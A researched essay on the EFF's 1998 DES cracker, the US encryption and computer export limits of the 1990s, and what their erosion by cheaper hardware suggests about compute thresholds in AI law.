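# The EFF's DES cracker and the erosion of compute thresholds by cheap hardware

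## DES, encryption export limits and the official claim that DES was too costly to break

The EFF DES cracker was a computer that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, built to break messages encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the most widely used encryption method in the world. It cost less than $250,000, and in July 1998 it found a DES key in 56 hours. US officials had been telling Congress that the same job took thousands of computers working for months, and US export law set its limits by the number of bits in a key. The case bears on whether a legal limit defined by an amount of computing can last as hardware gets cheaper. The same question now applies to laws on artificial intelligence (AI), some of which place duties on developers according to how much computation they used to train a model.

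### Keys and brute-force search

Encryption uses a procedure and a secret number, called the key, to make a readable message unreadable. In DES and similar systems, the sender and receiver use the same key to encrypt and decrypt the message. The procedure is public, so the message's secrecy depends entirely on the key. An opponent who finds no flaw in the procedure can still try one key after another until one decrypts the message, a method called brute-force search.

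How long the search takes depends on the key length, the number of bits (ones and zeros) in the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

- 40 bits: 2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776 keys
- 56 bits: 2^56 = 72,057,594,037,927,936 keys

There are 2^16, or 65,536, times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

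An exhaustive search finds the key, on average, after testing half the possibilities. If *n* machines each test *r* keys a second, finding a *k*-bit key therefore takes an average of 2^(k−1) / (n × r) seconds. Each added bit doubles the work, so adding ten bits multiplies it by 1,024, whereas adding machines or making them faster reduces the time only in proportion. But once a standard or a law has fixed *k*, the number of possible keys stays the same while the hardware needed to test them keeps getting cheaper.

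### How DES came about

In 1973 and again in 1974, the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for an encryption method to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted one that grew out of its work for financial customers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, evaluated the design and recommended changes. In 1977 the bureau issued the result as a federal standard, DES, which encrypts data in 64-bit blocks using 16 rounds and a 56-bit key.

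The NSA's role drew suspicion from the start. Some critics thought the agency had weakened DES's central substitution tables or hidden a backdoor for itself. NIST concluded in its history, *Data Encryption Standard*, that the changes had strengthened DES against attacks that were not yet public in 1977. The critics had more support for their concerns about key length. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *Unclassified Summary* (1978) that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", although IBM made the decision and agreed that 56 bits was more than adequate for commercial use.

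People were arguing over brute force before the standard came out. At a workshop in August 1976, the bureau's officials estimated that a search would take 17,000 years on the machinery they had, while most participants thought that a special machine costing $10 to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. The Senate committee declined to settle the matter, but reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. According to NIST, the standard's makers originally expected it to last 15 years, and both periods ended before the EFF's machine broke DES in 1998.

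DES still became a national industry standard in 1981, and American banks came to depend on it almost entirely to encrypt transactions. In December 1997, the security company Trusted Information Systems counted 281 foreign and 466 domestic products that used DES, between a third and half of the market, according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine*.

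### Export limits and key recovery

US export law treated encryption as a weapon. Most products that kept data confidential were on the US Munitions List, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption in other countries and to let the government see, and to some extent influence, what American companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign traffic would decline in the long run whatever they did, so the policy was from the beginning a way to buy time.

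In practice, 40-bit keys were the usual export limit for companies that wanted to sell software to the general public abroad. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, mass-market software that used the ciphers RC2 or RC4 with 40-bit keys moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. Stronger products generally needed individual approval, though products made only for banking could be of any strength, and American firms could usually get licences to use strong encryption in their own foreign offices. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a study of the dispute now called the crypto wars, found that many companies shipped weakened versions or stayed out of foreign markets.

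Kehl and colleagues date the start of that dispute to 1993, when the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which manufacturers were to put into telephones. The chip offered strong encryption, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key. Industry, privacy groups and technical experts objected, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that ended the proposal. The idea survived as key escrow, later called key recovery, in which a third party can obtain the key to encrypted data and the government can obtain it through that party. In the version that FBI director Louis Freeh described in *Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997), a trusted agent such as a bank or a private company holds the key. Users who lose their key can get it back from the agent, and police can get it by presenting the proper legal papers.

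At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration tied its export policy to this goal. On 30 December the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all encryption from the Munitions List except items designed or adapted for military use. The Commerce Department took over regulation of the removed items the same day. Its interim rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), let companies export 56-bit DES products without individual licences if they made "satisfactory commitments" to build or market products with key recovery and help set up the infrastructure for it. The rule described this arrangement as transitional.

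A company that made no such promise was still limited to 40-bit keys. Meanwhile, foreign competitors were selling products with 128-bit keys, as the House Committee on International Relations complained in *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), its report on a bill to lift most of the controls.

### The official case against brute force

Opponents of key recovery suggested that police who needed to read a message should buy fast computers and search for the key. From 1996 on, officials explained to Congress why they thought this was hopeless.

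An unsigned four-page paper, apparently from the NSA, circulated in Congress in June 1996. It estimated that a Cray T3D supercomputer with 1,024 processing nodes, which cost $30 million, would need just under 453 days to search 56-bit keys. The paper also disputed outside cryptographers' claims about special-purpose search machines. It argued that, in the NSA's experience, developing the first such machine typically cost about $10 million, and custom chips more often cost $1,000 apiece than $10. A month later, an administration statement, which survives in a mailing-list copy headed *New Clinton (anti-) Encryption Policy* (1996), said that the computers that handled all Social Security claims and payments would need years to decode one DES message.

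The NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell* (1997), gave a House subcommittee the fullest arithmetic. A student at Berkeley had just won a contest run by the security company RSA by finding a 40-bit key with 250 workstations, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour. Crowell worked out how long the same machines would need, on average, for longer keys:

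| Key length | Average time on 250 workstations |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 5.5 hours |
| 56 bits (DES) | 41 years |
| 64 bits | 11,000 years |
| 80 bits | 690 million years |
| 128 bits | 13 trillion times the age of the universe |

The figures agree with the formula above. Crowell concluded that long-term policy "cannot be based on bit lengths", since anyone can defeat any amount of computing power by choosing a longer key. He also pointed out that RSA had given the contestants part of the original text, which makes the right key easier to recognise.

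On 26 June 1997 Freeh and Crowell appeared before the House Committee on International Relations. The committee recorded the session as a classified briefing for its members, but a 64-page declassified transcript was circulating online a month later, according to a post that Farber forwarded, *Declassified crypto-hearing transcript now online* (1997). The source for the best-known exchange is the EFF, which opposed the officials' position. Freeh asked how many years it would take to break one message on a $3 million Cray, and Crowell answered, "64 bits, 7,000 years."

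That answer concerns a 64-bit key, though it is easy to misread as a claim about DES. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a DES key. The 7,000-year figure also matches an entry in Crowell's March statement, for 250 workstations that find a 64-bit key a third of the way through the search. The corresponding entry for a 56-bit key is 27 years. If speed rises in line with price, the NSA's estimate of 453 days on a $30 million Cray implies about twelve years on a $3 million machine, which is far less than 7,000 years but still too long to help a detective.

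By then, volunteers who had linked their computers over the Internet had broken a DES message in public. In June 1997, after about five months, they won another RSA contest, this time for a 56-bit key. Interhack's *What DESCHALL Means*, one of the organisers' own accounts, puts the number of machines at between 15,000 and 20,000. The House committee took the result as proof that export law was an anachronism, but officials took it as proof that 56-bit encryption was still hard to break. Robert Litt of the Justice Department, in *Privacy in a Digital Age* (1998), told a Senate subcommittee on 17 March 1998 that decrypting a single message with a 56-bit key "took 14,000 Pentium-level computers over four months". He said the FBI did not have such resources, "let alone the Jefferson City Police Department". He proposed what he called plaintext recovery, in which encryption products are designed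 so that police with legal authority can promptly obtain the readable text. He named key recovery as one of several possible ways to do this, and said the administration wanted industry to adopt such systems voluntarily.

The two sides were judging the same event by different needs. A bank needs to know whether any determined stranger could ever read its traffic, while the police may need to read one particular message by the next day. The officials' case is strongest when applied to the police. In *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety* (1996), Freeh cited kidnappings and other cases where lives depend on prompt decryption. The police would also have to break keys repeatedly. In July 1997 Freeh testified that encryption had frustrated 12 court-approved FBI intercepts in 1996, up from 5 the year before, and that the number of computer cases involving encryption or passwords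 had risen from 20 to 140 in three years. Not all of those involved DES, but at four months each, 140 DES keys would have kept Litt's 14,000 computers busy for more than 46 years, and the police would have had to own the computers instead of borrowing them from volunteers.

Litt also pointed out that lengthening keys is far easier than adding computing power, and that 128-bit encryption was already becoming commonplace. Cheap DES searches would not solve this problem, because they would help the police only against criminals who kept using DES.

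The case was much weaker as a claim about DES itself. The official timings all came from general-purpose computers, whether Social Security's machines, university workstations, a Cray or home PCs. None measured how fast a machine built solely to test DES keys could be, and the NSA paper dismissed such machines based on cost estimates that cryptographers rejected. A bank could also learn little from the Jefferson City police budget about what a foreign intelligence service could afford.

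### Compute thresholds in AI law

Legislators have since written related limits for AI. Developers measure training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties apply to the model or its developer. It is a proxy for what a model may be able to do, which is much harder to measure, just as 40 bits was once a proxy for how hard a product was to break.

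Like the export limit, a compute threshold set in law stays fixed until someone changes it, while computing gets cheaper. Cheaper hardware made the same 40-bit product easier to break, and it lets developers cross a compute threshold they could not have afforded to cross before.

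## The cryptographers' case and the machine that proved it

While officials timed searches on general-purpose computers, cryptographers were pricing machines that would do nothing but test DES keys. Such machines are far faster because DES runs slowly in software but quickly in hardware, and because a search chip needs very little input or output. Wiener (1993) calculated in *Efficient DES Key Search* that one $10.50 custom chip could test keys as fast as 2,500 Sun workstations.

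### The first estimates

When the government published the proposed standard in 1975, Whitfield Diffie, then at Stanford University, first estimated that a $650 million machine could break DES in a week. He and his colleague Martin Hellman worked on the design until the price had fallen to $20 million and the time to a day, as Diffie recalled in *Foreword* (1998), his introduction to EFF's book about its machine.

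Diffie and Hellman published a design for a key-search machine in 1977. It would use a million chips, each testing one key per microsecond, so trying all 2^56 keys would take about 20 hours and an average search about 10. In *Privacy and Authentication* (1979), they put the average cost of finding a key at $5,000 and predicted that the machine's price would fall to $200,000 within the decade.

Diffie had already presented a draft at the National Bureau of Standards workshop in August 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) records the argument that followed. A working group estimated the cost of several machines. The one closest to Diffie and Hellman's also had a million chips and needed about 20 hours to try every key, but the group priced it at $72 million, did not expect it before 1990 and gave it a 10 to 20% chance of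 success.

Much of the disagreement was about the price and supply of chips. Diffie and Hellman assumed a price of about $10 per chip and the working group assumed $50, while an engineer from Motorola thought that an order for a million would cost closer to $100 each. He also thought that only RCA could supply so many chips of the right type, and not for another four or five years. Diffie argued that a bigger machine would be no harder to design, because each chip works alone and sends results only to the unit above it, and that a few broken chips would hardly matter. The 17,000 years that the bureau's officials quoted was the time a single test unit, built from 205 ordinary chips, would need to try every key.

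An engineer from Bell Telephone Laboratories named McDonald made the workshop's most accurate forecast in passing. He described a machine that would cost about $1 million and take nine years to try every key. Processing speed for a given amount of power was rising tenfold every four years, he said, so in about eight years such a machine would need only a month. *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, Clayton's survey of the published designs, lists one from 1984 by Hoornaert, Goubert and Desmedt that would use $1 million worth of chips to find a key in two weeks on average, or to try every key in about a month.

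At the bureau's second workshop, in September 1976, one participant guessed that a machine able to find a key a day would cost $200 million, and said nobody would ever build it. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) also records claims that the cost would fall tenfold every five years. At that rate the machine would cost $200,000 by 1991. The participants still concluded that 56 bits was adequate for business at the time, and that anyone who needed more could encrypt twice, with two chips in series.

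### Custom chips and the 18-month rule

Critics could dismiss the early price estimates as guesses about future technology, so Wiener, of Bell-Northern Research in Canada, designed his chip down to the individual logic gates for a manufacturing process that was already mature. The chip has a separate circuit for each of DES's 16 rounds, arranged like an assembly line, so it works on 16 keys at once and finishes testing one on every tick of a 50 MHz clock. A $1 million machine would hold 57,600 of these chips and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Development would cost another $500,000.

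Even then, expert estimates differed widely. Wiener compared his design with an earlier one by Garon and Outerbridge, who had projected that a $1 million machine would take nine days in 1995, about 60 times as long as his. Four years later, in *Efficient DES Key Search An Update*, Wiener (1997) estimated that newer chips had cut his design's time to 35 minutes.

In January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and five other specialists estimated how quickly attackers with different budgets could find a DES key. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, they calculated that an attacker with $300,000 could do it in 19 days with off-the-shelf programmable chips, or in 3 hours with custom ones. An intelligence agency with $300 million could do it in 12 seconds.

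They also worked out how long a key must be to stay safe, using the common version of Moore's law, in which the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. Each doubling cancels one bit of key length, so a key that must last *y* years needs about *y* / 1.5 extra bits, or 13.3 for 20 years, which they rounded up to 14. They thought 75 bits was the minimum against well-funded attackers in 1996, and so recommended 90 for new systems. Applying the same rule to the past, they noted that a 56-bit key in 1975 had been about as strong as a 70-bit key was in 1995, and that 61 bits would have been enough in 1975 to put a search just out of reach. People at the 1976 workshop had predicted a tenfold fall in cost every five years, which is almost exactly the same rate.

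Clayton thought the group's figures for programmable chips were optimistic. Two Berkeley researchers, Goldberg and Wagner, had found that $45,000 of these chips would take a year to find a key, which is about three times worse per dollar than the group's estimate. But a factor of three equals less than two bits of key length, so the error barely affects the recommended length.

The group's forecast for small attackers was also close. They expected that in ten years $10,000 worth of programmable chips would find a DES key in less than a week, down from a year and a half. In 2006 teams at the universities of Bochum and Kiel in Germany built COPACABANA, a machine with 120 such chips, for about $10,000. It found a key in just under nine days on average.

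### How EFF's machine worked

EFF began its project in 1997, planning to use programmable chips. It switched to custom chips after meeting Paul Kocher of the company Cryptography Research, who knew hardware designers able to make them cheaply in batches of a few thousand. EFF's *Overview*, the opening chapter of its book *Cracking DES*, explains the design.

An ordinary PC directs about 1,500 custom chips, each containing 24 search units. The PC sends the chips two 64-bit blocks of the encrypted message and a table of the byte values that might plausibly appear in the original, such as letters, digits and punctuation. It also gives each search unit its own range of keys. The search then runs as follows:

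1. A search unit decrypts the first block with its current key and looks up each of the eight resulting bytes in the table.
2. If any byte is implausible, the unit adds one to the key and starts again.
3. If all eight are plausible, it decrypts the second block with the same key and checks that as well.
4. If both blocks pass, the unit stops. The PC, which checks on the chips every few seconds, examines the key more carefully and restarts the unit if the key is wrong.

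The chips only have to discard nearly all the wrong keys. Suppose 69 of the 256 possible byte values count as plausible. A wrong key then produces a plausible byte about one time in four, and eight in a row about once in 4^8 = 65,536 tries. Checking one block would leave the PC with about 2^40 keys, or a trillion. Checking a second block would cut this by another factor of 65,536, to 2^24, or about 17 million, which a PC could check in a reasonable time.

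This also meant that the machine did not need the known text that RSA gave its contestants, which Crowell had complained about. In tests, EFF recovered the keys to Microsoft Word, Excel and Eudora files knowing only which program had created them.

A search unit takes 16 clock cycles to test a key, so at 40 MHz it tests 2.5 million keys a second. The machine gets the rest of its speed by running many units in parallel. On average, one chip would take 19 years to find a key, a board of 64 chips 109 days, and a cabinet of 12 boards nine days. EFF planned to cut the average to 4.5 days by using two cabinets, which it salvaged from Sun workstations made around 1990.

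### The contest and the cost

The machine's first success was solving a puzzle that Matt Blaze had set in 1997. The puzzle was to find a DES key that turns a block of one repeated byte into a block of another repeated byte. Blaze knew of no such key, so nobody could have given the machine the answer in advance.

It then entered RSA's latest contest, which started at 9 a.m. on Monday 13 July 1998. The machine had 35,868 search units running at the start:

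- 35,868 × 2.5 million = 89.7 billion keys a second
- 2^55 keys ÷ 89.7 billion a second = about 402,000 seconds, or 4.65 days on average

The machine found the key after 56 hours, on the afternoon of Wednesday 15 July. The key lay 24.8% of the way through the search, so the machine did half the work of an average search. Trying every key would have taken more than nine days. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the Internet, was 39 days. EFF announced the result later that week.

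EFF budgeted $210,000, with $80,000 for designing, assembling and testing the machine and $130,000 for materials. Volunteers wrote the software in a few weeks, and the team had fewer than ten members, none full-time.

These figures were the first public test of the estimates in the unsigned 1996 paper. The paper estimated that design would cost $10 million, and EFF spent less than a hundredth of that. EFF's materials cost about $85 per chip, including the boards, power supplies, cooling and PC, while the paper estimated about $1,000 for the chip alone. The cryptographers' estimate was too low, since Wiener's $1 million machine works out at about $17 per chip on the same basis as EFF's $85.

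### Comparing the designs

Doubling the number of chips halves the search time, so price multiplied by average search time stays roughly the same for a given design, whatever its size. This product is therefore a fair way to compare a $200 million machine with a $10,000 one, and lower is better. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| Design | Price | Average search | Price × time (dollar-days) |
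|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 | $20 million | 10 hours | 8.3 million |
| First workshop, 1976 (Meissner) | $72 million | 10 hours | 30 million |
| Second workshop, 1976 (Branstad and colleagues) | $200 million | 1 day | 200 million |
| Hoornaert and others, 1984 (Clayton) | $1 million | 2 weeks | 14 million |
| Wiener, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 146,000 |
| Blaze and colleagues, 1996, off-the-shelf chips | $300,000 | 19 days | 5.7 million |
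| Blaze and colleagues, 1996, custom chips | $300,000 | 3 hours | 38,000 |
| Wiener, 1997 | $1 million | 35 minutes | 24,000 |
| EFF machine, 1998 (built) | $210,000 | 4.5 days | 950,000 |
| COPACABANA, 2006 (built) | $10,000 | 9 days | 90,000 |

On price for performance, EFF's machine looks more than six times worse than the design Wiener had published five years earlier. Part of the gap arises because Wiener's $1 million leaves out development costs. If both prices include development, or neither does, EFF's machine is about four times worse. Its chips were slightly faster than those in Wiener's design, at 60 million keys a second against 50 million, but each cost far more because they were made in a small batch.

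The table also suggests that Diffie and Hellman's 1977 price was too low for the technology of the time, because their figure is better than that of the 1984 design. They expected a $200,000 machine with a 10-hour search by the end of the 1980s. Such a machine would score 83,000, which Wiener's 1993 design did not match even on paper. The critics of DES were right that the price would collapse, but they expected it several years too early.

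EFF's machine was an inefficient version of one that specialists already knew how to build, and EFF admitted that there was "nothing revolutionary" in it. Wiener's paper had been public for five years, but EFF thought it had changed neither what companies bought nor what Congress believed, and a working machine was harder to dismiss. EFF put the design in the public domain and published the circuit diagrams and source code so that others could check or copy them. It published them only on paper because posting them on the Internet might have been a crime under export law.

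Unlike a volunteer network, a machine in one room could also be used secretly. Diffie pointed out in EFF's announcement that a vast Internet collaboration can't be hidden, so it can't be used to read secret messages. The police objection still partly held, since an average search of 4.5 days is too slow for a kidnapping. EFF estimated that about 200 times as much hardware would cut the search to half an hour and cost no more than $40 million.

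In January 1999 EFF and distributed.net, the volunteer network that held the earlier record, jointly won RSA's next contest in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Nearly 100,000 PCs took part, according to EFF (1999). By Clayton's figures, the single EFF machine provided about 45% of the average search speed. The team was lucky again, finding the key after searching 22% of the possible keys.

### The end of the 56-bit limit

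On 16 September 1998, two months after the contest, the White House announced that companies could export 56-bit products to most of the world after a single review, without promising key recovery. In December the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, lifted controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, but kept controls on stronger ones. This was a new restriction for members that had not controlled mass-market software at all. In January 2000 the Commerce Department went further and let American companies sell encryption of any key length to non-government customers in most countries after a technical review.

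The September decision was due with or without EFF's machine, because the administration's 1996 offer on 56-bit exports was set to expire after two years. The National Research Council had also recommended in 1996 that 56-bit DES products be easy to export. Software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors and had formed a lobbying group, Americans for Computer Privacy, to get rid of the controls.

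The new limits also suggest that the machine did not drive the policy. EFF's demonstration was an argument for keys much longer than 56 bits, yet the government freed exports at exactly the length EFF had just shown to be weak. Wassenaar's 64-bit allowance was not much safer against a rich opponent. Wiener had calculated in 1993 that a $10 million machine could find a 64-bit key in 3.7 days. An intelligence agency could accept both limits without giving up much. The machine did make it harder to present 56-bit exports as a generous concession, or to ask companies for key recovery in return.

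By January 2000 the courts were adding to the pressure. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption source code, had challenged the export rules, and a federal district court ruled them unconstitutional in 1997, before the machine existed. An appeals court panel agreed in May 1999, although the full court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case. Industry pressure and litigation explain the removal of key-length limits better than the DES cracker does, because the machine could not break a 128-bit key.

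Work on replacing DES had also begun before July 1998. In 1997, NIST started the search for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. The message that EFF's machine decrypted in the contest read, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." NIST chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, in October 2000 and published it as the new standard in November 2001.

The machine probably had more influence on what people did in the meantime. EFF advised users to switch immediately to triple DES, which runs DES three times with different keys. Wiener had recommended it in 1993. In October 1999 NIST made triple DES the preferred method for federal agencies and allowed ordinary DES only in older systems. Diffie had predicted that people would keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in it, and NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2005.

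## The case that limits set in computing power expire

While the US government was fighting over key lengths, it also limited exports of fast computers, and it had to raise that limit seven times in eight years. Critics of compute-based rules say both controls show that when legislators choose a figure that marks something rare and expensive, hardware gets cheaper until the figure describes an ordinary product. The government can then either raise the figure and give up control over machines it once thought dangerous, or keep it and try to police goods that anyone can buy.

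*How powerful AI gets cheap*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, applies this argument to AI. The US Navy paid $50,000 for each of its codebreaking machines in 1943, about $1 million today, and the government kept a near-monopoly on cryptography while cryptography required hardware that expensive. The public-key method RSA became public in the late 1970s, but consumer computers could not run it until the early 1990s. By 2000 the controls on cryptography had collapsed. The essay predicts the same for AI, which is also expensive to design, easy to copy and cheaper to build as computing gets cheaper. Another LessWrong essay, *Restricting dangerous research*, also concludes that export controls on algorithms fail easily, but puts more weight on how fast research spreads. People who make this argument cite encryption policy or computer export limits, and none of them seems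 to cite the EFF's machine.

Encryption is an awkward precedent for AI because cheap computers mostly helped people use encryption, whereas the worry about AI is that cheap computers will help people do harm. The limits on computer exports are a closer match to compute thresholds because the law stated them as an amount of computing power.

### Seven rises in eight years

The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated with a fixed formula. In 1992 it required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress. The limit then rose as follows. From 1996 the figures are for sales to countries such as China, India and Russia, and some of the rises took effect months after they were announced.

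| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The Bureau of Export Administration's 1994 rule defined a "supercomputer" as any machine rated at 1,500 MTOPS or more. By 2001 the Pentium III chips in ordinary PCs ran at 930 to 2,630 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell any of those desktops to the Chinese military.

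From 1994 to 2002 the limit rose 974-fold. Doubling every 18 months, the rule that Blaze and colleagues used for key lengths, would have raised it about 40-fold. Faster chips therefore explain only part of the increase. Much of the rest came from machines that combined many processors, and from the government's desire to help American companies keep their foreign customers.

Officials also forgot to update some of their limits. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that a 500-MTOPS figure in the licensing rules had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main limit rose. One anti-terrorism control still started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s.

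### Clusters of uncontrolled computers

A buyer who could not get a fast computer could link slow ones. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit was 28,000. One Indian organisation that advertised its clusters was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes. GAO also reported that MTOPS had become a poor measure even of single computers, because it depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved between the processor and memory.

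The Clinton administration reached much the same view in its last days. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware" and that the administration would prefer to drop most of them. The administration kept them because a 1997 law required the government to use MTOPS. It set the new limit at 85,000 MTOPS because, an official explained at a White House briefing, the Defense Department thought "relatively unskilled individuals" could easily network uncontrolled computers to reach that speed.

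In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the unit it used to measure computing power. The new measure counts only 64-bit floating-point operations, the kind that scientific computing needs. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which were common in specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for others. The limit became 0.75 "weighted teraflops", or 2.5 trillion operations a second for a machine built from ordinary processors. The bureau chose this level partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

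*When and how control regimes fail* (2017), a post on a cybersecurity policy blog, proposed that most export controls lapse automatically after one to five years. It called limits on processor speed "insane". Its reason was that Moore's law was dead, not that chips were improving too fast.

### What the auditors found in 2002

The government's auditors doubted that the market had forced the last increase in the limit. The White House announced the increase in its *Statement by the Deputy Press Secretary* (2002) as a way to protect national security while letting American companies compete. Officials justified it by saying that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would be widely available by early 2002, and that these servers would reach nearly 190,000 MTOPS. Industry representatives had told Defense officials that the servers would flood the market.

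GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the justification. In *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002), it reported that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. Demand was also small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so American exporters already had looser rules than their competitors in those countries.

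GAO had already testified in *Challenges and Changes For Controls on Computer Exports* (2000) that the government relaxed controls based on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not on what they had sold. Commerce officials told the auditors in 2002 that they lacked the resources to check foreign availability themselves.

Government departments also disagreed about clusters. The State Department accepted that the 2002 justification had gaps, but argued that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control anyway. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. GAO's experts thought clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. Searching for DES keys avoids most of this difficulty because the chips work independently,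 so EFF's machine is weak evidence that clusters could do every job a supercomputer did.

Fast computers were still dangerous. According to GAO, machines of 190,000 MTOPS or less met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs, and a 2001 Energy Department report judged that 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials said they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on what the computers could do. By then the limit reflected which computers were on sale, or sometimes which were expected to be, rather than how dangerous they were.

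### Chip controls today

In *H200*, the technology policy analyst James Lewis argues from this record that today's limits on AI chip exports to China will fail too. He says the MTOPS limit was hard to maintain because buyers could combine slower chips that needed no licence, and because the government had to keep updating the limit as foreign chips improved. His larger objection is that controls encourage the target country to build its own industry. China now ranks third in chip production, and Lewis expects new controls to strengthen its AI and chip industries. He says encryption limits also helped foreign competitors.

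Current chip controls have the same weakness with clusters. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls work only if the government can stop restricted buyers from combining slower chips or renting faster ones through the cloud, and that they provide no way to do this.

But Lewis's history leaves out cases where slowing an opponent was useful. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, argue that the Western embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc broadly worked for 45 years. Its main weakness was enforcement, because smugglers sent computers through third countries and allied governments often ignored this. Soviet ministries also outbid each other for the same smuggled machines, which wasted many of them. Galeev and Sastry expect less from controls on China, which has a large export industry and can recruit foreign engineers.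 Their account suggests that price is only one factor in how long a control lasts.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also rejects the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. Even so, it suggests compute thresholds as one of several layers of control.

The comparison with encryption came up again in June 2026, when the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive named the models instead of relying on a compute figure. The Commerce Department lifted it at the end of the month after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing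 the model's return*).

### Two ways a training threshold erodes

AI gets cheaper through better hardware and better training methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown separate the two in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, and the difference matters for a law that sets its limit in FLOP.

Price-performance is the amount of computation that a given sum buys. If it doubles every *d* years, a training run that costs *C* today will cost this much after *t* years:

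C × 2^(−t/d)

When hardware gets cheaper, a training run above the threshold still uses the same number of FLOP, so the law still covers the model, but more developers can afford to train one. DES weakened in the same way, because the number of possible keys stayed fixed while the hardware needed to search them got cheaper.

Algorithmic efficiency concerns how much compute a given capability needs. If that amount halves every *h* years, a capability that needs *F* FLOP today will need this much after *t* years:

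F × 2^(−t/h)

More efficient training reduces the number of FLOP a model needs, so a developer can build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. According to *How powerful AI gets cheap*, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was probably more than seven times as efficient to train as the best earlier designs when it appeared in 2017.

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, report that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years. If hardware price-performance doubled every 18 months, better hardware accounts for a factor of 6.3 and better methods for the remaining factor of about 32.

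The table applies those rates to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The $100 million starting price is a round number chosen for illustration.

| | At the start | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | $16 million |
| Compute needed for the same capability | 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Cost of the same capability | $100 million | $500,000 |

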